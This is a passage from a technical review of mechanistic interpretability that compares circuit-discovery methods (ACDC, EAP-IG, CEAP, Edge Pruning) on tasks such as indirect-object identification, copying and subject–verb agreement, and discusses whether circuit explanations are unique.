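A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers, each with four layers and four heads per layer, on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under the copying rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and output the token that followed it. Under the memory rule, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the last token in a fixed table memorised during training.

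Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not memory, and disabling the MLP blocks after the first layer did the reverse. The researchers then ran their usual analysis on those six.

| | Same rule, new sample | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of the transferred circuit | 0.999 | 0.58 |

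The index for different rules was only slightly above the 0.14 expected from the circuits' sizes. An accuracy of 0.58 is close to guessing, since scoring compared just two candidate answers. Transfer efficiency was −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The analysis can therefore tell two mechanisms apart when one depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks, which is a very large difference. Two mechanisms that used the same heads but passed different signals between them would be much harder to separate, and the control did not include such a case.

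### Subject–verb agreement

Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement with another 75 circuits. Each model had to choose between "is" and "are" after a singular subject followed by a plural noun, or the reverse. The researchers could match word length in only three frequency bands and based their main comparison on those.

Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99.6% to 103.8% of the complete circuits' accuracy on average. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped almost as much as circuits from the same band (0.54 and 0.59 in Pythia-1.4B), so here too most of the difference between bands would have appeared without any change in frequency. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 percentage points.

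Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger on this task, and in four of the five models they transferred less well than circuits for common words. This supports the view that the asymmetry in copying came from circuit size. The researchers did not repeat the swaps of internal states or the EAP-IG comparison on this task.

These results differ sharply from those of Wu and colleagues, whose agreement circuits for GPT-2 small fell into two groups with almost no edges in common. Both the models and the input changes were different. Substituting a rarer noun keeps the noun in the same position, whereas some of Wu and colleagues' templates move it away from the end of the prompt.

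### Why one edge can replace another

ACDC can turn a small difference between inputs into a large difference between circuits. For Pythia-1.4B, it removed an edge if doing so changed the output by less than about 0.00063 on its measure of divergence. Suppose a model has two routes, P and Q, either of which is enough to copy the target, and removing P changes the output by 0.0006 on common words and 0.0007 on rare words (both numbers are invented). On common words, ACDC removes P and then keeps Q, because Q is the only route left. On rare words, it keeps P and can then remove Q. The two circuits then share neither route, although the full model has both routes on both kinds of word.

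The band-specific edges do seem to be marginal choices. When Makou and colleagues ranked all edges by their EAP-IG scores, 59% to 84% of the band-specific edges fell below the cut-off for a circuit of the same size. Edges in the universal core ranked well above it.

Researchers have seen backup mechanisms in several models. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers take over when someone disables the regular ones. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports a similar response in DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B, where disabling one attention layer during factual recall causes another to increase its effect. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a general explanation.

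When a head is disabled, later components usually make up for only part of the lost effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text instead of prompts for one task. The amount of compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. One cause is that the model rescales the residual stream according to its overall size before computing the final scores, so removing one head's contribution changes the weight of everything else. Sparse sets of neurons also contribute to the compensation.

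Compensation after damage does not show that the undamaged model uses both routes. A backup head may do little until an ablation changes its input. Researchers who use ablation to find circuits can then mistake the backup head for part of the normal mechanism, or conclude that the head it replaces is unimportant. Makou and colleagues therefore distinguish the Hydra effect from their own finding that several sets of edges pass the same tests. They consider it unproven that the intact model runs several independent routes, and say that the way to test this would be to ablate several circuits together.

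*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which two circuits with few common edges produce the same answers. Suppose the two sets of edges contribute so similarly to the output that no token's score differs by more than δ between them. Switching sets can then lower the correct answer's score by at most δ and raise a rival's by at most δ, so the answer cannot change if the correct answer always leads by more than 2δ. The proof treats each edge's effect as approximately linear. It also assumes that two such sets exist, which only experiments can establish for a real model. Because the result covers only the circuits' answers, it does not show that they perform the same computation.

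### Degeneracy and redundancy

Makou and colleagues compare their result to degeneracy in biology, where structurally different elements perform the same function. Biologists distinguish degeneracy from redundancy. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, define redundant elements as interchangeable, so they succeed and fail together. Degenerate elements produce the same output under some conditions but different outputs under others. A researcher who observes a system under only one set of conditions can't tell the two apart.

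Their clearest example is a circuit of neurons that moves the teeth in a crab's stomach. Experimenters can start its rhythm by stimulating a particular neuron or by applying a peptide. The two resulting rhythms are similar but depend on different neurons and mechanisms. Powell and colleagues (2021) tested both with the same two disturbances. A hormone made the rhythms diverge, although it acted on the same current in the same neuron each time. Input from a sensory nerve affected both in similar ways. From the second test alone, they would have had no reason to think the mechanisms differed.

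Paclet and Duprat conclude that degeneracy is always relative to a system, an output and a disturbance. By that standard, the circuits from different frequency bands are interchangeable for copying when the disturbance is a change of frequency. Whether they are redundant or degenerate depends on how they respond to other disturbances. Makou and colleagues tried one other change in Pythia-160M, removing the ten unrelated words between the two copies of the sequence. Circuits from prompts with and without those words had a Jaccard index of 0.54, and transfer efficiency was 97%. This extends the result to prompt length, but the model could still use the same copying rule.

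Circuits can also match a model's correct answers without reproducing its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested four IOI circuits for GPT-2 small, one found by hand and three by algorithms. The circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The model makes few errors on this task, so the discrepancy barely affects average accuracy. Errors tend to have small margins, but the discrepancy remained when Zhang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers with similar margins.

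Adding 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the published circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The omitted heads had been influencing the model's choices, but a test on correct answers could hardly detect them. The copying study relies mainly on accuracy, which can be the same for circuits from different settings even when they disagree on individual examples.

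### Different edges, similar steering vectors

A method for changing model behaviour shows the same contrast between unstable edges and a stable result. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, build one from sparse autoencoder features in several layers. They connect two features in successive layers if both are active on the same prompt and point in similar directions. They keep the connections that are more common on prompts showing the target behaviour than on contrasting prompts, then average the directions of the connected features in each layer.

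The table shows the effect of changing the prompts used to build the vectors in Gemma 2 2B. Edge overlap is the Jaccard index, and vector similarity is the cosine, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The first row compares circuits from two random samples, and the other rows compare new circuits with the original one.

| | Toxic text: edge overlap | Toxic text: vector similarity | Sycophancy: edge overlap | Sycophancy: vector similarity |
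|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random samples | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| New contrasting prompts, same source | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated web text as contrast | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

With new random samples, the edges for sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) changed considerably, but the vectors and their effect on behaviour stayed nearly constant. Part of this stability comes from averaging, since replacing a few of many features barely changes the direction of their average. The edges also record which features occur together, and Saadatinia and colleagues do not claim that each edge is causal. A stable vector is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than a successful transfer test.

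Different edges can lead to the same intervention, but a change in prompt format can also alter the intervention. For toxic text, a vector built with unrelated web text as the contrast still worked, although its circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.07 with the original. For sycophancy, using web text removed the effect completely. The original prompts were multiple-choice questions and the web text was not, so the method could no longer separate features for sycophancy from features for multiple choice. Even a new set of contrasting prompts from the same source reduced the sycophancy effect from 0.070 to 0.014.

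### What follows for prompt-specific circuits

The frequency experiments undermine one argument for prompt-specific circuits. A low Jaccard index between the circuits for two templates does not show that the model uses two mechanisms, because circuits from repeated extractions on one kind of prompt can overlap just as little. Researchers need to measure that baseline and test whether each circuit works on the other template.

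But the experiments do not show that the circuits for different templates are also equivalent. Makou and colleagues changed only the words in their prompts and kept the format fixed, so the model never needed a different way to find the answer. Wu and colleagues found that the circuits for agreement overlapped substantially within each group of templates and hardly at all across groups. This pattern looks more like the two-rule control than the frequency bands. In that control, the mechanisms did differ, and overlap fell from 0.79 within a rule to 0.21 between rules. The resemblance isn't proof, because the overlap figures come from different models and methods.

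The study of frequency also treats an edge as the same wherever in the prompt the model uses it, because ACDC made one decision per edge for all token positions. If the model depended on an edge at the first name in one kind of prompt and at the second name in another, the circuits would look the same and would transfer. This is a minor problem when the prompt format is fixed, and Makou and colleagues found only slight differences between bands in where the shared edges mattered. But if the name order changes, it could hide the difference under study.

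Different prompts may also send different signals through the same edge. Franco and colleagues found that head 9.9 is a name mover for both ABBA and BABA prompts but receives different signals in each. An edge carries everything that one component sends to another, so a circuit made of whole edges could include both signals and transfer perfectly. Makou and colleagues cite this case as a warning that shared components need not perform identical computations, but they did not test whether features inside a component specialise.

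A transfer experiment on name order could settle whether the ABBA and BABA circuits are equivalent. Researchers would extract several circuits from separate samples of each order, then run every circuit on new prompts of both orders. If BABA circuits do about as well on ABBA prompts as circuits found on ABBA prompts do, the difference between them does not matter for the task. If they do no better than an empty circuit, the BABA circuits lack something that ABBA prompts require. The result would mean little unless the experiment met three conditions:

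- Each circuit must keep only the traced signals, at the positions where the model used them. Researchers should define positions by role, such as "the repeated name", because counting from the start of the prompt would make transfer fail for a trivial reason.
- The corrupted prompts should keep the order of the first two names and replace the later mention with a third name. An empty circuit would then have a margin near zero, which gives the baseline that was missing from Wu and colleagues' pair of agreement prompts.
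- The comparison should include the size of the margin and the prompts that the full model gets wrong. On DoubleIO prompts, the published IOI circuit was almost perfectly accurate for a reason that did not apply to the full model.

Inserting the signal from a BABA prompt into an ABBA prompt would not by itself show whether the model uses one procedure for both name orders or a separate one for each. In a BABA prompt the answer is the second name, so the inserted signal should make head 9.9 attend to the second name, which is wrong for ABBA. Separate procedures would produce this error, but so would a single procedure that finds where the repeated name first appeared and avoids that position, because the inserted signal would contain the wrong position.

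Even if transfer between the two orders succeeded, the circuits could be either redundant or degenerate. DoubleIO prompts would be a good further test because both names occur twice, so the usual procedure gives no clear answer. Two circuits that produce the same name on every ordinary IOI prompt might produce different names on DoubleIO prompts.

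## The view that no single circuit can be identified

Makou and colleagues found circuits with different edges that worked about equally well on every frequency band, so it mattered little which one a researcher reported. The choice matters more if circuits that pass the same tests describe different computations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many such circuits in networks small enough to check every candidate.

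Méloux and colleagues borrow the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one value for each of its parameters. By analogy, an explanation of a network's behaviour is identifiable if only one candidate meets the accepted criteria. Two explanations can differ without conflicting, for example when one describes single neurons and the other whole layers. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ on the algorithm or where in the network it runs.

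The more candidates pass, the more easily a small change in a prompt can tip a discovery method from one to another.

### Every candidate in a network that computes XOR

The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Researchers can look for an explanation in two ways. They can first find a part of the network that gives the right outputs, then interpret its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. Or they can start with a proposed arrangement of gates and search the network for neurons that implement them.

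An even smaller network, invented for illustration, shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. It has inputs *A* and *B* and two hidden neurons:

*h*₁ = *A* + *B*
*h*₂ = max(0, *A* + *B* − 1)
output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂, which counts as 1 if it is above 0.5

| *A* | *B* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

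On one interpretation, *h*₁ is an OR gate (any activation above 0 counts as 1), *h*₂ is an AND gate, and the output is 1 when OR is 1 and AND is 0. On another, *h*₁ counts as 1 only when its activation is exactly 1, so *h*₁ already computes XOR and the output copies it. Both interpretations fit all four rows, but they differ on where the network computes XOR.

Patching can distinguish between the two interpretations. If we run the network on *A* = 0, *B* = 1, but replace *h*₁ with its value from *A* = 1, *B* = 1, which is 2, the output becomes 2 − 0 = 2 and counts as 1. The first interpretation predicts this, because OR is still 1 and AND is still 0. The second incorrectly predicts 0, because the XOR of two 1s is 0.

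In the network that Méloux and colleagues trained, patching was not enough to leave one explanation. That network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 combinations in all. They then tested two algorithms by patching:

- (*A* OR *B*) AND (*A* NAND *B*), where NAND is 0 only if both inputs are 1;
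- (*A* AND NOT *B*) OR (*B* AND NOT *A*).

Both algorithms passed perfectly. Between them, they fitted the network in 159 ways, each matching the gates to neurons differently. But the two algorithms imply different intermediate steps inside the network. When exactly one input is 1, both intermediate gates of the first algorithm are 1, whichever input it is. In the second algorithm, only one of the gates is 1, and the input determines which one. The intermediate gates therefore show which input was 1 in the second algorithm but not in the first.

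Some of the 45,500 combinations may be trivial variants, since swapping the labels 0 and 1 on a neuron turns AND into NAND without changing the network, but the two algorithms do not differ in this trivial way. Larger networks also had far more valid candidates. Depending on what Méloux and colleagues counted, the median was 8 or 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer, the smallest size they tried, and about 3,700 or 910,000 for those with five, the largest. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the same kind of search finds incompatible explanations even for random networks, which have learned nothing.

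It is unclear how this carries over to language models. They have many more parts, which should increase the number of candidate explanations. But an explanation of XOR only has to fit four input combinations, while a language task can have thousands of prompts, any of which could rule out a candidate. Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, so they have to look for cases where more than one circuit explains the same behaviour.

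### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) carried out the most direct search for multiple circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They gave each edge in GPT-2 small an adjustable score and trained the scores to select a small set of edges that can do the task alone and without which the rest of the model fails. They set every edge outside the circuit to zero, which is a harsher test than replacing its value with one from a corrupted prompt. To find a second circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first.

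On IOI, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the model. Both gave the correct name the higher score on every prompt. They shared 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.041), while two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of prompts, mostly from the BLiMP grammar tests, pairs of circuits had an index of 0.05 to 0.11, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

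The penalty accounts for much of the difference. Without it, two searches from different random starting points gave IOI circuits with an index of 0.185, well above chance, so a researcher repeating an ordinary search should not expect an overlap as low as 0.041. The penalty is still reasonable in a search for counterexamples, since one pair of good circuits with little in common is enough to refute uniqueness. The components overlapped much more than the edges, with an index of 0.64, but chance alone would give about 0.54 because each circuit used around 70% of all components.

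Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that, unlike backup heads, such circuits are all active when the model runs normally. Their own results make this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, which is no better than guessing, even though about 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. Neither possibility is consistent with two complete mechanisms running side by side.

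### A circuit with three edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues also ran the penalised search 20 times on IOI. The circuits averaged 928 edges and together used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. They take this as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core.

With everything except those 11 edges set to zero, however, the model still chose the correct name more than 90% of the time. With only three of them, its accuracy was 86.7%. These three form a single path from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of attention head 10.7, and from there to the output. When the researchers deleted the three edges from the larger circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. The 20 circuits therefore share a core, at least when IOI includes both name orders, but it has too few edges to show up when overlap is measured by edge count.

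The path probably doesn't work the way the full model does. Head 10.7 receives nothing from the prompt through its query and key, so it must attend to every token equally. Wang and colleagues classed it as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. It would therefore lower the score of the repeated name, which appears twice, more than that of the correct name, which appears once. That would solve ordinary IOI prompts by counting names. On DoubleIO prompts, where both names appear twice, the path should favour neither name, whereas GPT-2 small usually predicts the right one. This explanation is an inference from which edges the path contains, but running the path on DoubleIO prompts would easily test it.

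Chen, Jin and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that none of the three edges is indispensable. First, removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing any two cut it to about 31%. If the edges only formed a single path, removing one should be enough to break it, so they must also matter in other ways. Second, when the researchers excluded all three edges and searched again, they found no good circuit for IOI as a whole, but they found good ones for ABBA prompts alone and for BABA prompts alone.

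The second argument is weak because each name order by itself is a much easier task. A circuit that always outputs the first name in the sentence would be perfect on ABBA prompts without detecting which name is repeated. Such a circuit offers another explanation of the model's answers on those prompts, but it doesn't explain how the model identifies indirect objects. Identifiability also depends heavily on the prompts, because circuits that would fail on the full set can pass when one name order is left out.

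### What the mathematical argument guarantees

Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a general counting argument for expecting alternative circuits. They assume that every circuit has *s* edges chosen from *E*, and that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the model's scores. A circuit's effect is then a list of *D* numbers, one for each score on each prompt. They divide the range of each number into intervals of width δ. If there are more circuits than combinations of intervals, at least two circuits must fall into the same combination, so their effects differ by at most δ on every score. If the circuits outnumber the combinations by enough, some such pair must also have few edges in common.

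The number of combinations grows exponentially with *D*, and therefore with the number of prompts. The proof treats each head or MLP block as one edge, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. Even with one score per prompt and only two intervals for each score, combinations outnumber circuits once the test includes 156 prompts, and the argument no longer guarantees a match. Counting every edge separately raises this limit because it allows many more circuits, but each added prompt still makes a match harder to guarantee. Alternative circuits may exist beyond the limit, as the experiments suggest, but the counting argument guarantees them only when the test is small compared with the model.

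Results from other language models are limited. Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated the search on Pythia-160M and again found that 20 circuits had little in common, but those circuits averaged only about 80% accuracy on IOI. Makou and colleagues take their results as a sign that the problem persists beyond toy networks, but interchangeable circuits do not clearly count as incompatible explanations.

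### Which neurons change "Scar" to "Simba"

Researchers often support an explanation by intervening on a group of neurons and showing that the answer changes. In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published an example with Qwen3-32B. The model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons associated with the film, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire removed 18 random neurons instead, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

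This shows that the 18 neurons matter, but not whether all of them are needed or whether others would work equally well. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small single-author preprint, investigated those questions in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz used groups of 12 neurons, which have only 4,096 subsets each, so he could test every subset. He did not test Goodfire's neurons.

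The first of his two studies is a warning about the usual checks. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to the effect of the group. Zeroing the group also worked on reworded questions and reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

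By these standards, the neurons look like part of a mechanism for recalling capitals, but the margin barely changed when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. Zeroing the neurons therefore removed a constant that the model relies on, and he found no sign that they carried information about any particular capital. A comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, because it tests only whether the selected neurons matter more than others.

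In the second study, the model had to combine two facts. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", it had to identify Simba first and then Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept the 10 or 11 that each model could answer with a clear margin. He then patched in the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question, "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?". An answer counted as flipped if the model scored the intermediate name ("Simba") above the correct one.

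| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

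The last row is evidence against a unique circuit, but most of these cases come from questions on which the model was unsure. Among the flipped questions, two separate subsets could each flip the answer in 13 of the 15 with a clean margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results, so the difference between the two groups may be exaggerated.

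Adding up the effects of individual neurons would produce the same pattern, and in this study the effects did roughly add up. If they add up exactly, two separate subsets can each flip the answer only if their combined effect is more than twice the original margin, which is easier when the margin is small. The two subsets may then be halves of one group of neurons that all do the same thing, rather than rival mechanisms. With a larger margin, the same neurons would look like a single indispensable group.

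The flips also make the neurons look more specific than they are. When Yavuz patched in activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by a median of 85% to 92%, so some of the effect comes from disrupting the original answer, regardless of what replaces it. The groups did work on rewordings of their own question but had little effect when applied in the same way to other questions. Since all the subsets come from 12 preselected neurons, the study can't show how many alternatives exist elsewhere in the model.

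### Whether an explanation has to be unique

The simplest argument for uniqueness is that two incompatible accounts of how a model works can't both be true. If a set of neurons records which input was on according to one account but not the other, at least one account is false. A researcher who can't tell which one is false has not yet explained the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a form of scientific realism because the field aims to discover the one true algorithm.

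This argument is weaker when the accounts concern different neurons, because a network with spare capacity may do the same calculation twice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two situations in which several explanations fit the same behaviour. In underspecification, there is too little evidence to decide between the explanations, and more evidence should narrow them down. In overdetermination, the explanations are all true, because the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

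A realist can answer that the one true explanation of an overdetermined behaviour includes all the mechanisms that produce it. This standard is reasonable, and Wang and colleagues' completeness test applied something like it to IOI, but meeting it means giving up on finding a single small circuit. If the computation is spread over most of the network, the complete account may be hardly simpler than the network itself. Méloux and colleagues also point out that people prefer a single coherent story, which may explain why uniqueness seems such a natural requirement but doesn't justify it.

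The pragmatic reply is that an explanation needs to predict the model's behaviour and help people control it, and that several explanations may do this equally well. An engineer who wants to stop a model from repeating a name needs an intervention that works, whether or not others would also work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this position, treating an explanation as a simplified model built to answer a stated set of questions about the network, including what would happen under particular interventions.

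Explanations that agree on the stated questions can disagree on the next one, which is a problem for this reply. A circuit that always outputs the first name predicts GPT-2 small's answers on ABBA prompts but gets BABA prompts wrong, which is a practical failure for an engineer. Real alternatives seem to diverge like this in some cases but not others. Makou and colleagues found their circuits interchangeable, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits produced by different analytic choices were not. Engineers can also control a model's behaviour without understanding it. Zeroing Yavuz's 12 neurons reliably lowers the margin on capital questions, but someone who concluded that the neurons store capitals would be wrong about what else the intervention might affect.

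The pragmatist should add new phrasings to the list of questions. But each addition rules out some of the candidates, so this moves towards the third proposal, making the criteria stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for anyone who thinks uniqueness is essential, and also discuss requiring an explanation to pass several complementary tests.

Some evidence suggests that stricter criteria make circuits more similar. Chen, Jin and colleagues used Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, with two different goals. When a circuit had only to make the correct answer more likely than the incorrect one, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.064. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest index was 0.340. On a task of completing Python documentation, the lowest index rose from 0.109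 to 0.344. The researchers suspect that the stricter goal keeps edges unrelated to the task, because matching every probability requires general machinery for English or Python. If so, the circuits agree more partly because they are less specific to IOI. Even with the stricter goal, about two thirds of the edges in the least similar pairs were in only one of the two circuits.

Some criteria can also favour the wrong candidate. Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that does the task, but for IOI this favours the three-edge path, which probably succeeds by counting names. And if several mechanisms are each enough to produce a behaviour, a rule that always selects one will hide the others.

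A criterion can also be so strict that almost no circuit passes. Under causal abstraction, the formal version of the patching test in the XOR example, an algorithm fails unless it matches the network under every intervention. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to reason about partial or imperfect explanations. The published IOI circuit only approximates GPT-2 small's behaviour, so it would fail such a test, as would nearly every other circuit found in a language model. To allow for approximate explanations, researchers have to choose how much error to accept, and accepting more error lets more of the rival circuits pass.

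## How much circuits vary because of sampling and analysts' choices

All four views depend on comparing circuits, but two circuits can differ even when the model does the same thing in both cases. Discovery methods use a sample of prompts, and many estimate an edge's effect instead of measuring it. The researcher also chooses the settings. A difference between the circuits for two wordings is evidence about the model only if it is larger than these sources of error would produce alone.

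### Resampling and paraphrasing

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and report its error. The three had earlier worked on the search for every explanation of the XOR network. Here they tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, greater-than (completing a range of years) and subject–verb agreement. They varied the prompts in three ways:

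- Bootstrap resampling draws prompts at random from an existing data set and puts each one back before the next draw. If the new set is as large as the old one, some prompts appear several times and about 37% are missing.
- A generator produces entirely new prompts for the same task.
- Paraphrasing replaces the prompts with reworded versions.

The study compared circuits by Jaccard index and by circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. Bootstrap resampling gave an average overlap of 0.561 and an error of 0.440. Paraphrasing gave the most consistent circuits of the three conditions, with an overlap of 0.799 and an error of 0.150, although Wu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that paraphrased prompts can yield dramatically different circuits.

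These averages cover different tasks because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. The next table shows overlap, with circuit error in brackets, for the five model-task combinations that have results for all three methods.

| | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Greater-than, instruction-trained Llama | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
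| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| IOI, instruction-trained Llama | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |

On these five, the average overlap is 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. The gap between the first two is odd, because statisticians use the bootstrap to imitate the variation between fresh samples. It should give roughly the same overlap as new prompts.

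For IOI, the likely explanation is that the original data set was a poor basis for finding circuits. Llama-3.2-1B's circuit on the original prompts had an error of 0.65 before any resampling, almost the same as the bootstrap average of 0.66. On newly generated prompts the error was only 0.15. The greater-than errors are similar in all three columns, so the gap there must have another cause, perhaps the number of prompts. The 0.561 figure is not a good general estimate of EAP-IG's sampling error. Punzo and colleagues got overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 from new random samples with the same method, while Makou and colleagues got overlaps as low as 0.385 with ACDC. Researchers have to measure this baseline separately for each model, task and method.

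Paraphrases are more fairly compared with new prompts, which caused at least as much variation. Wording could still matter, because EAP-IG averages its scores over a data set. If each paraphrased set contained a mixture of wordings, every set would produce a similar mixture of circuits.

Many of these circuits are also too small for the overlap to mean much. Méloux and colleagues started with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more only until a path connected the input to the output. On the agreement task, GPT-2 small's circuit had an overlap of 1.00 under resampling, but it usually had only one edge, which must therefore run straight from the input to the output and bypass every head and MLP block.

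### Changing the settings of one method

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the variant of EAP, the way it combined scores across prompts, or the values that replaced the ablated edges. For the instruction-trained Llama model, they compared the circuits from seven combinations of settings with a median circuit for each task. On the greater-than task, five of the seven circuits had the same error, 0.20, so a researcher could not have chosen between them by error alone. The overlap of those five with the median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 0.571.

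Some overlaps are very low because the circuits differ greatly in size. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, one setting produced a circuit with 448 edges and the median circuit had 7, with a Jaccard index of 0.016 between the two. Since 7/448 is 0.016, the larger circuit must contain all of the smaller one, although the index alone makes them look almost entirely different.

The edges EAP selects are also far from random. Across 330 circuits found in GPT-2 small with many combinations of prompts and settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared. But only 94 of those edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and only 7 in more than 80%. EAP seems to identify a small region of the model fairly reliably, but the edges it keeps within that region depend heavily on the settings.

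### Changing how the method scores an edge

Some of the variation comes from estimating effects instead of measuring them. For GPT-2 small on IOI, Méloux and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the exact effects of ablating each edge, one prompt at a time. The exact effects also varied between prompts, so some of the variation is real. But EAP's scores consistently varied more, relative to their average, than the exact effects did.

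Wu and colleagues designed CEAP, or conductance-based EAP, to reduce the error. Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in *n* small steps. Let *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ be an activation's values along the way, and *g*₀, *g*₁, … the slope of the output metric at each step. Then

EAP-IG score = (*a*ₙ − *a*₀) × (*g*₀ + *g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ₋₁) / *n*

CEAP score = *g*₀(*a*₁ − *a*₀) + *g*₁(*a*₂ − *a*₁) + … + *g*ₙ₋₁(*a*ₙ − *a*ₙ₋₁)

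EAP-IG gives every slope equal weight. CEAP weights each slope by how far the activation moves during that step, which matters because an activation can barely change for most of the path and then jump. In this invented example with two steps, both activations rise by 10 in total:

| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Movement in each step | 1, then 9 | 5, then 5 |
| Slope in each step | 4, then 0 | 1, then 1 |
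| True effect on the output | 4 | 10 |
| EAP-IG score | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| CEAP score | 4 + 0 = 4 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

EAP-IG ranks A above B, although B matters more. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate contributions, CEAP always ranks edges correctly and EAP-IG can rank them incorrectly. In a transformer, later components combine the contributions in more complicated ways, so the proof supports CEAP but doesn't guarantee that its rankings are correct in a real model.

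To test it, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 for each task, found a circuit for each sample, and compared all six pairs. They did this separately for each template, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's in some cases and about as much in others. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so CEAP did not gain its consistency by choosing edges irrelevant to the task. CEAP is a worthwhile improvement, but some variation between samples remains, as do the differences between templates, which Wu and colleagues found using CEAP.

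### When a paraphrase gives a better circuit

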